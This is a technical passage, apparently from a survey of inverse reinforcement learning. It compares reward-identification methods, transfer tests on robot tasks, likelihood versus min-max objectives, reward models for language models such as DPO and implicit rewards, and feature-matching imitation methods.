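CSIL, NAIL and the unrestricted form of AIRL all recover $\log \pi_E$ plus a constant as the reward. In the two-room example, this is the reward for pressing left. An agent trained on it keeps making the expert's choices even after they no longer lead to the same places.

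### A known reward for one action

Econometricians usually supply the missing information with an anchor action, whose reward the analyst already knows in every state. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is engine replacement, whose cost is part of the model.

At the anchor action $a_0$, the equations for $Q$ and the policy combine into

$$V(s) = r(s,a_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a_0] - \log \pi(a_0 \mid s).$$

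Only $V$ is unknown. It satisfies one linear equation per state, and a discount below 1 guarantees a single solution. Adding $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ to $V(s)$ then gives $Q$ for every action, and subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state gives the reward. Kang's proof follows these steps and works for environments with random transitions and for rewards that depend on actions.

In the two-room example, if the analyst assumes that pressing right has zero reward, the equations give $V = 3.22$ in both rooms and a reward of 1.39 for pressing left. If the analyst instead assumes that pressing right has a reward of 2.77 in A and zero in B, the equations give the same rewards for pressing left, which is the reward for being in A. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, since it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. That is fair as long as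 the environment stays the same. When the reward is reused in a different environment, the anchor's value is a factual assumption, and setting it to zero for convenience can lead to the wrong reward.

The classical estimators also need the transition probabilities. Kang describes a newer estimator, GLADIUS, that does not need them. It fits $Q$ to the expert's choices and to the equation for $Q$ at the anchor action. Random next states bias the squared error in that equation, as they do in IQ-Learn, so GLADIUS trains a second function to predict the next state's value and subtracts that function's squared prediction error. This makes the problem min-max again, though the inner problem is only a regression.

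The table compares the approaches in the two rooms, assuming an exact fit, an entropy weight of 1 and the same discount throughout.

| Source of the reward | Methods | Reward learned | Time in A after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final discriminator | GAIL | The same everywhere | 50% |
| Log of the expert's policy | NAIL, basic CSIL, unrestricted AIRL | 1.39 more for left | 20% |
| Smallest equivalent reward | IQ-Learn, ML-IRL without a network | 0.55 more in A, 1.11 more for left | 30% |
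| State-only restriction | f-IRL, and state-only AIRL, ML-IRL or PIRO | 2.77 more in A | 80% |
| Known reward for pressing right | Anchor-action estimators | Depends on the assumed value | 20% or 80% in the two cases above |

### Tests in changed conditions

The best-known transfer test uses demonstrations from a healthy four-legged ant robot running forward. Experimenters then shrink and disable two of its legs, so it needs a different gait. Ni and colleagues trained new policies for the disabled ant on the rewards recovered by f-IRL and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, then scored those policies on the true reward.

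| What transferred | Return on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| GAIL's policy | −29.9 |
| AIRL's reward | 130.3 |
| Maximum-entropy reward | 145.5 |
| f-IRL's reward | 141.1 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

All three learned rewards got the disabled ant moving forward, but with less than half the return that the true reward produced. The scores for f-IRL and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning are too close to rank. Both methods used state-only rewards, which probably matters more here than the choice of divergence.

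The table doesn't compare GAIL's reward with the others, because GAIL's row scores a policy trained in the old body and run in the new one, while the other rows score policies retrained in the new body. Ni and colleagues copied the GAIL and AIRL scores from Fu and colleagues, and their own AIRL runs scored lower than the published result. They give the number of demonstrations as 16 in one place and 32 in another. With up to 50 demonstrations, f-IRL's best run reached 232.5, but a best run isn't comparable with the other rows.

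Chen and colleagues tested PIRO on a lunar-landing game by learning a reward in still air and then adding random wind. They show example flights under the learned reward, most of them successful, and acknowledge some failures. They give no scores or comparison with other methods. Wind may be a mild change, like the unreliable buttons, in which case even a reward for copying the expert's actions might do fairly well.

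A learned reward can also help an agent learn a new task in the same environment. Ni and colleagues used f-IRL to learn a reward for spreading visits evenly over a square room. They then set a different task, with a reward of 1 at the far corner and 0.1 at two nearer corners. An agent trained with soft actor-critic alone always ended up at one of the nearer corners. Using the learned reward as a shaping potential improved the final scores over a range of settings. This reuse is relatively safe because a poor potential can slow learning but can't change which policy is optimal.

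### Several environments, several experts

Demonstrations from a second environment can supply the missing evidence. If the expert in the two rooms switches to pressing right after the wires are swapped, the expert wants to be in A. If the expert keeps pressing left, the expert wants to press the left button itself. In this example, choices under both wirings determine the reward up to a constant, even when it may depend on actions, because each environment allows its own set of free numbers and only a constant shift is compatible with both.

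Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, study several experts in one environment who share a goal but have different habits. Pooling their demonstrations can make the most common habit look like part of the goal. The method keeps each expert's data separate and adds a penalty that is large when multiplying the reward by a number slightly above or below 1 would improve the fit for one of the experts. The aim is a reward that relies only on features relevant to all of them.

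On a small grid where most demonstrations followed one of three paths, ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning overfitted the data, while the version with the invariance penalty took all three paths into account. Ovinnikov and colleagues then learned rewards for five simulated robots from ten demonstrations each, and used them to retrain policies after randomly altering body mass, joint range, motor range or friction. With altered body masses, rewards from plain AIRL led to a score of 581 on the ant, compared with 3,168 for the expert. A standard smoothness penalty raised the score to 1,194. They report that the invariance penalty improved on both, and that it also helped GAIL and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

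This is encouraging, but they chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot and report the best settings. The variety among the robot demonstrations also came from random noise added to trained policies, which is a poor substitute for experts with different habits. Nor can the penalty resolve the shaping ambiguity. In the maximum-entropy version with a single reward output, it measures the gap between each expert's average total reward and the learner's. When the expert and learner start from the same states, shaping changes both totals by the same amount, so the gap stays the same. The penalty may remove accidental features of the data, but something else is needed to separate the reward from the dynamics.

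### When no demonstrator is optimal

Everything so far assumes an expert who is at least soft-optimal. A group of people who each know part of a task may include no such expert. Maximum-likelihood methods then tend to reward whatever the group did most often, including its common mistakes.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep a whole set of possible rewards instead of fitting one. For each demonstrator $k$, the user declares a bound $\varepsilon_k$ on how far that person falls short of the best possible return. A reward stays in the set if

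$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{k}[r] \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the average over demonstrator $k$'s occupancy measure. These conditions are linear in the reward and an auxiliary value function, so standard linear programming can handle them in small problems. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set.

The set converges to the right rewards if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. Kim and colleagues prove that it can also converge when no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that every badly wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's bound. This second result needs nearly exact bounds, because a loose bound leaves wrong rewards in the set and one that is too tight can exclude the true reward.

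A constant reward always satisfies the conditions, so they don't determine a single reward. Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a deliberately poor baseline policy. As in IQ-Learn, this final choice is a matter of preference, but here the demonstrators have already narrowed the set of possible rewards.

The method was tested on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20, averaged over 20 random maps. With maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the shortfall barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550.

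The second test used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and five demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model preferred the correct answer over an answer with at most one mistake 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy baseline averaged 32%, worse than guessing. Both tests used the training environment, so they measure how well a method combines partial skills, not whether its reward transfers.

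### Retraining and carrying over

A reward equal to the logarithm of the expert's policy would pass f-IRL's retraining test, even though it contains only the expert's action probabilities. Passing the test therefore does not show that a reward describes a goal.

To test whether a recovered reward captures the expert's goal, the experimenter has to change the environment so that the expert's old actions lead to different states, then train a new policy on the frozen reward. The log-policy reward is the natural baseline because it rewards only copying the expert's actions, with the same amount of retraining. The ant test makes the right kind of change but lacks this baseline, so it can't show how much of f-IRL's score of 141.1 came from learning the expert's goal.

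## Learning a reward or optimising the policy directly

Anyone who only wants to imitate the expert in the expert's own environment can fit a policy directly to the demonstrations. If they learn a reward first, they then need reinforcement learning to get a policy from it, and this step probably takes up most of the running time of methods such as PIRO. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, learning a reward first doesn't optimise a better objective than fitting the policy directly.

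### One objective in two forms

Each reward in a class of candidates has exactly one soft-optimal policy, so the class of rewards also defines a class of policies. Min-max inverse reinforcement learning searches over the rewards, while maximum likelihood searches over the policies they induce. With unlimited data, both methods always lead to the same policy. With a finite set of demonstrations, they still do as long as nothing in the environment is random.

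The derivation of ML-IRL contained most of the proof, since it showed that the average log-likelihood equals the return gap minus the learner's entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write the relation for a single trajectory. With a fixed number of steps, no discounting and an entropy weight of 1, it is

$$\underbrace{J(r) - \sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{min-max loss}} \;+\; \sum_{t} \delta_t \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_{t} \log \pi_r(a_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{likelihood loss}}, \qquad \delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s_t, a_t\big].$$

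Here $J(r)$ is the maximum total of reward and entropy, averaged over starting states, and $\pi_r$ is the soft-optimal policy. Each $\delta_t$ measures how much better the next state turned out than the agent could have expected. The sum also includes a similar term for the starting state. These terms average to zero over unlimited data, and in a deterministic environment they are zero at every step. In both cases the two losses agree for every reward, so they have the same minimum.

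The result also works in the other direction. Suppose the rewards are $\log \pi$ for any class of policies whose log-probabilities are bounded. A policy's probabilities sum to 1 in every state, so the soft value $V$ is zero everywhere and the luck terms vanish, even in a random environment. Min-max inverse reinforcement learning over these rewards is therefore exactly behavioural cloning. Basic CSIL, NAIL and unrestricted AIRL end up with this kind of reward.

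Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and behavioural cloning score policies the same way but search different sets of them. Cloning usually searches all the policies a network can represent, while inverse reinforcement learning searches those that are optimal for some candidate reward.

### What luck does to the fit

The choice between the two forms matters in random environments. Suppose an agent can press a safe button that pays 0 or take a gamble that pays 4 or −2 with equal probability, or 1 on average. The unknown is the weight the expert puts on money. Its true value is 1, so a soft-optimal expert gambles 73% of the time. In 100 recorded decisions, the expert gambles 73 times and wins 40 of them.

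Maximum likelihood uses only the expert's decisions. The odds of gambling were 73 to 27, so the estimated weight is $\ln(73/27) = 0.99$. The min-max form instead chooses the weight so that the soft-optimal policy's expected winnings match the expert's average of 0.94 per decision. An agent would have to gamble 94% of the time to expect that much, so the estimated weight is 2.75. The expert won three or four more gambles than expected, and this luck makes the expert appear greedier in the min-max estimate. One more win would have raised the average to 1, which only an agent that always gambles could expect to earn, so the estimate would have been infinite.

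In large samples, the min-max estimate in this example needs about 34 times as many demonstrations as the likelihood estimate to be equally accurate. ML-IRL has the same weakness, even though "ML" stands for maximum likelihood, because its update follows the gradient of the min-max form.

The min-max form has the advantage of always being convex in the reward, because it is a maximum of functions that are each linear in the reward. The likelihood form generally isn't convex when transitions are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with a two-step problem. The agent first chooses between a sure route to room Y and a coin toss between rooms X and Y. In either room, it then chooses between a button with an unknown reward ($x$ in room X, $y$ in room Y) and a button worth nothing. In the only recording, the expert takes the coin toss, lands in Y and presses the button with the unknown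 reward.

| Reward in X | Reward in Y | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.29 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.64 |
| −4 | 2 | 1.48 |

The function isn't convex, because it is higher in the middle row, which is halfway between the other two, than at both ends. A high reward in Y explains the second choice in the recording but makes the first look odd, because the expert risked missing Y. Without convexity, gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to avoid getting stuck, though this doesn't prove that it would. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm for random environments can make the best use of the data and still run in reasonable time.

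The problem goes away when only the starting state is random. The likelihood form is then convex again, which covers language models answering a variety of prompts and most simulated robots. (With a neural network, either form can still be non-convex in the network's weights.)

### How fast the error falls

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the environment and cloning doesn't, so one might hope that it needs fewer demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for it were worse than those for cloning, with an error that shrank only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improve this to $1/n$ for the KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's. They assume that

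- the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known, bounded features, with a limit on the size of the weights
- the entropy weight is positive
- every change in the feature weights changes the soft-optimal behaviour
- there are enough demonstrations for the estimate to be near its limit already.

The expert doesn't have to visit every state, or even be soft-optimal for any reward in the class. If no such reward exists, the bound applies to the error beyond that of the best achievable fit.

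In a deterministic environment with a soft-optimal expert, classical statistics gives an expected divergence of about $d/(2n)$, where $d is the number of features and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. With ten features, 100 demonstrations give about 0.05 and 200 give half that. Under a $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate, halving the error would take four times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, for estimating the weights, so no other estimator of them could do much better.

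Foster and colleagues had already obtained the same rate for cloning policies whose logarithm is built from $d$ features, so the new result lets reward learning match cloning but not beat it. Which method is better depends on whether the expert's reward or the expert's policy has a short description.

### A short description of the goal

Suppose an expert walks to one cell of a 10-by-10 grid and stays there. If the reward is 1 in a single goal cell and zero elsewhere, there are 100 candidate rewards. There are $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, policies that pick one of four directions in every cell. Guarantees for maximum likelihood typically require a number of demonstrations that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. That logarithm is 4.6 for the rewards and 139 for the policies, about 30 times as large.

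A single demonstration of a shortest path between opposite corners of a 10-by-10 grid reveals the goal but crosses only 19 cells. A policy with a separate entry for each cell learns nothing about the other 81, whereas an agent that knows the goal can plan a route from any of them.

By the equivalence theorem, this gain comes from the short list of candidates, not from using a reward. Maximum likelihood over the 100 policies that head for some cell would do just as well. In an open grid, those policies are easy to write down, since "move towards the goal" describes them all. In a maze, the right move in each cell depends on where all the walls are, while the reward is still specified by a single cell. The practical way to list the policies is then to list the goals and plan for each one.

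A short list of candidate rewards can also leave out the right one. If the expert takes a detour to avoid mud, no single-goal reward explains it. An agent trained on the best-fitting goal would walk straight through the mud, while a cloned policy would copy the detour.

### When judging is easier than generating

The counting argument doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same network. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why a separate reward model still helps when training language models. They work mainly with preference data (pairs of responses where a person preferred one) and say that analogous arguments hold for demonstrations.

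Swamy and colleagues compare a direct method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), with a two-stage method. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The two-stage method fits a reward model to the same pairs of responses and then trains the policy on that reward. They prove that both methods give the same policy if the reward model can represent the same set of functions as a policy's log-probabilities and both optimisations are exact. Neither the reward model nor fresh samples from the policy add information, since the reward model that labels the samples learned from the same pairs.

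They prove a similar result for demonstrations. SPIN, the self-play method, raises the log-probability of each demonstration and lowers that of the model's own output. With a linear loss, its expected update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning. Because a model's probabilities add to 1, the average gradient of its log-probability over its own samples is zero, so the term for the model's own output vanishes.

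In practice the two-stage method did better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. To isolate the effect of the reward model, they used DPO with the same settings in both conditions. The two-stage version drew 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model and used the best and worst as a new preference pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, this raised the win rate by about 10 to 12 percentage points over direct DPO, whether they used all the preference data or only a fraction. The reward model could also improve a policy that DPO had already trained on the same data.

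Their explanation is that checking a summary is simpler than writing one, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples even when they could represent complicated ones. The first stage finds a simple reward. The second searches only the policies that are good under that reward, as in the maze, instead of every policy the network could represent. One piece of evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

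The results fit other explanations less well. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, though more fresh samples should have helped more if they worked simply by making the optimisation easier. Reward models also kept their advantage when all the training pairs came from one policy, though it should have disappeared if it came only from their ability to learn from more varied data.

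Swamy and colleagues then ran two tests in which judging a summary was about as hard as generating one. In the first, they limited summaries to two words, and the gain from the reward model shrank to about one percentage point at most. In the second, they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a person's reference summary the output reproduces in order. Judging perfectly by this score requires the reference, which could then be copied as the output. The reward model gave no improvement in this test, but another round of direct DPO gave a small one, so the scores still had room to improve.

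These predictions were correct, but other explanations fit them too. Two-word summaries leave little room for errors to build up, so any benefit of training on the model's own output should also shrink. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has no access to the references for new posts, so it is bound to estimate the score poorly, whatever the reason reward models normally help. The experiments are good evidence that reward models help on some tasks and not on others, but they are less conclusive about why.

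The argument also applies to methods without an explicit reward model. Swamy and colleagues point out that turning a soft Q-function into a policy takes one exponential, while turning a reward into a policy takes reinforcement learning. Learning a Q-function is therefore about as hard as learning the policy. If that is right, IQ-Learn loses the benefit of a simple reward by removing the separate reward model, except for whatever its penalty on the reward restores.

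### Rewards read off a policy

Swamy and colleagues also found that rewards computed from a policy's log-probabilities were less accurate than those from a separate reward model, even on new data of the same kind as the training data. They attribute this to the same cause, since such a reward must also serve as a generator. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, confirm the gap but dispute the cause.

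The comparison uses two rewards built from the same language model and trained on the same preference pairs with the same loss. The explicit reward is a weighted sum of the model's internal activations at the end of the response. The implicit reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the log-ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original one. CSIL learns a reward of the same form, but from demonstrations. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

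| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse when the wording changed but the task stayed the same. When the task itself changed, it did as well or better, so implicit rewards do not always generalise worse.

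Razin and colleagues showed this weakness clearly in a smaller experiment. They trained an explicit and an implicit reward to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree, using four hand-written versions of each response. Both rewards were perfect on those versions. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit one was right only 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

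A training step that raises an explicit reward for one response also raises it for others with similar activations, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar activations. An implicit reward can rise only if the probability of particular tokens rises, which lowers the probability of the alternatives. The most likely alternatives are often other ways of saying the same thing, so training on "yes" can lower the reward for "sure". In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed activations, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward does no better than chance on tokens missing from the training data.

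They tested the rival explanation on a problem where generating an answer is much harder than judging one. The task is to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but no efficient general method for finding one is known. On new networks, the implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, yet the model behind it never generated a correct route. They also prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers rises by no more than a fixed factor. If that factor is 10 and the original model finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model may still need 100 million attempts.

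This undermines the claim that implicit rewards are inaccurate because the same model must also generate responses. Policies trained in two stages may still be better partly because judging responses is easier than generating them, as Razin and colleagues accept. They suggest that implicit rewards' sensitivity to wording could be another reason, since DPO trains an implicit reward.

Both studies used preference pairs, so they provide indirect evidence about methods that learn from demonstrations. The mechanism should carry over to any reward made of log-probabilities over a vocabulary. It applies less strongly to robots with continuous actions, because a typical policy that makes one action more likely also makes nearby actions more likely.

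### What planning adds, and what only a reward can do

Because behavioural cloning and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning share an objective, any advantage of reward learning in states the expert never visited comes from planning. That advantage was large in CSIL's windy grid.

An agent can also practise in the states it reaches itself without learning a reward. DAgger, an older method, runs the learner and asks the expert what to do in each of those states. This works well if the expert is available to answer, but DAgger can't be used with only a fixed set of recordings. Reuse does require a reward, and if the agent's body or environment changes, that reward must describe the goal.

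### Matching features without a reward model

Someone who needs a policy but not a reusable reward can skip the reward model. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) train the policy directly to match the average features of the states the expert visits.

Let $\phi(s)$ be a list of numbers describing a state, such as a robot's height and speed. A policy's successor features are the expected discounted totals of these numbers:

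$$\psi_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, the policy's return is simply $w \cdot \psi_\pi$. As EBFT does for text, the method avoids an adversarial search for the weights by using the gap $g = \psi_E - \psi_\pi$, where $\psi_E$ comes from the demonstrations. The policy can therefore descend the squared gap, whose gradient is

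$$\nabla\, \tfrac12 \|\psi_E - \psi_\pi\|^2 = -\,g \cdot \nabla \psi_\pi.$$

This is an ordinary policy gradient for the reward $g \cdot \phi(s)$, with $g$ fixed during the step. In each round, the method estimates the learner's successor features, subtracts them from the expert's, and takes a policy step on the resulting reward. A network can learn successor features the same way as a Q-function, with one output per feature, so the method fits into existing reinforcement learning algorithms.

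In the A/B case, with features that record which outcome occurred, the gap is 0.3 for A and −0.3 for B when the learner chooses A half the time. Both gaps are zero when it chooses A 80% of the time. As with GAIL, the policy steps have to be small.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning computes the same gap when its reward is a weighted sum of features, but it adds each gap to a stored set of weights and keeps the policy soft-optimal for the reward those weights define. Successor feature matching uses each gap once and discards it, so it ends training with no reward weights to reuse.

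Matching features is enough to match the expert's return when the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. The return gap is then at most the length of the weight vector times the length of $g$. The learner only has to match what the reward depends on, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour see as a possible advantage over cloning.

A learner can match the expert's average features perfectly and still behave badly if the features are poorly chosen. Suppose the racing driver passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and the only feature is the car's sideways position. The expert's average position is the middle of the road, which a learner can match by driving straight into the obstacle. Adding the square of the position as a second feature would distinguish the two.

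Jain and colleagues report that the method can learn from a single demonstration and improves performance on various control tasks. Like f-IRL and state-only ML-IRL, it needs only the expert's states. A learner that only has to imitate evidently needs neither a discriminator nor a stored reward.

### Combining a reward with action targets

*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses both routes at once. Its method, FA-OPD, has a teacher and a student. The teacher is a flow-matching model, a relative of diffusion models that turns random noise into realistic data in a series of small steps. It can represent experts who solve a task in several ways, but it is slow to run and hard to train with reinforcement learning. The student is a small, fast network that outputs a bell curve over actions, and only the student controls the robot.

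The student practises in the environment and gets two kinds of feedback from the teacher. One is a reward for each state-action pair it visits. The teacher tries to reconstruct the pair twice, once as expert data and once as student data, and the two errors give the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \frac{\text{error as student data} - \text{error as expert data}}{0.1}.$$

If the errors are 0.30 and 0.25, the reward is 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% probability that the pair came from the expert. The teacher keeps training to tell the two sources apart, so this part is adversarial. (Wan and colleagues print the training loss in a form that has no minimum. This is probably a slip, since they give the standard form elsewhere.)

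The other kind of feedback is a target action. In every state the student reaches, the teacher generates an action the expert might have taken, and the student receives a penalty proportional to the squared distance between its own action and the teacher's. This resembles DAgger, with a learned model in place of the expert.

The reward accounts for long-term consequences, but it can be badly wrong in states far from the demonstrations. The target gives precise guidance at each step, but it doesn't indicate which of the student's deviations matter later. Squared distance also causes a problem, as with the racing driver, when the teacher sometimes steers left and sometimes right, because the student minimises the penalty by steering down the middle. The reward then has to push the student to one side.

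Wan and colleagues report that FA-OPD beat strong baselines on six navigation, manipulation and locomotion tasks, and was much more robust when demonstrations were noisy or few. Performance fell well short of the full method when they removed either the learned reward or the direct action matching, so the two can complement each other in imitation.

FA-OPD uses AIRL's reward formula but doesn't build the policy's action probability into the classifier. Its reward therefore becomes uninformative as the policy approaches the expert, as GAIL's does, and isn't worth keeping after training.

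### The methods side by side

Sun and van der Schaar sort imitation problems partly by whether the learner can interact with the environment and whether it learns a reward. Interaction is often the main expense for robots, whereas for language models it requires only computing time.

In the last column of the table, "same dynamics" means that a new policy trained on the final reward should match the expert in the original environment if training went well. "New dynamics" means that the reward may also work in a changed environment, under the conditions in the previous section.

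| Method | What it reduces | Reward | Reinforcement learning inside | Environment access | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Forward KL between trajectories | None | None | No | None |
| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon, state-action | Discriminator output, fades | One policy step per round | Yes | None |
| f-IRL | Chosen f-divergence, state marginals | Explicit, state-only | Full run per reward step in theory, shortened in practice | Yes | New dynamics |
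| ML-IRL, PIRO | Forward KL between trajectories | Explicit | Partial training per reward step | Yes | Same dynamics; new dynamics if state-only |
| AIRL | Reverse KL, state-action, if steps are small | Explicit, inside the classifier | One policy step per round | Yes | Same dynamics; new dynamics if state-only |
| NAIL | Reverse KL, state-action | Density ratio plus log of the old policy | Larger policy update per round | Yes; O-NAIL no | Same dynamics |
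| IQ-Learn | Usually chi-squared, state-action | Implicit, from the Q-function | None with few actions, otherwise a policy network | Optional | Same dynamics, approximately |
| LS-IQ | Chi-squared to an expert-learner mixture | Implicit, biased by fixed targets | Policy network trained throughout | Yes | Doubtful |
| PWIL | Upper bound on Wasserstein distance | Fixed rule, depends on the episode so far | One full run | Yes | Same dynamics, with the demonstrations at hand |
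| CSIL | Forward KL for the clone, then return | Log-ratio of clone to reference policy | One full run | For further training | Same dynamics |
| Successor feature matching | Distance between average features | Feature gap, fades | One policy step per round | Yes | None |
| FA-OPD | Classifier-based divergence plus squared action error | Reconstruction errors, fades | Policy steps throughout | Yes | None |
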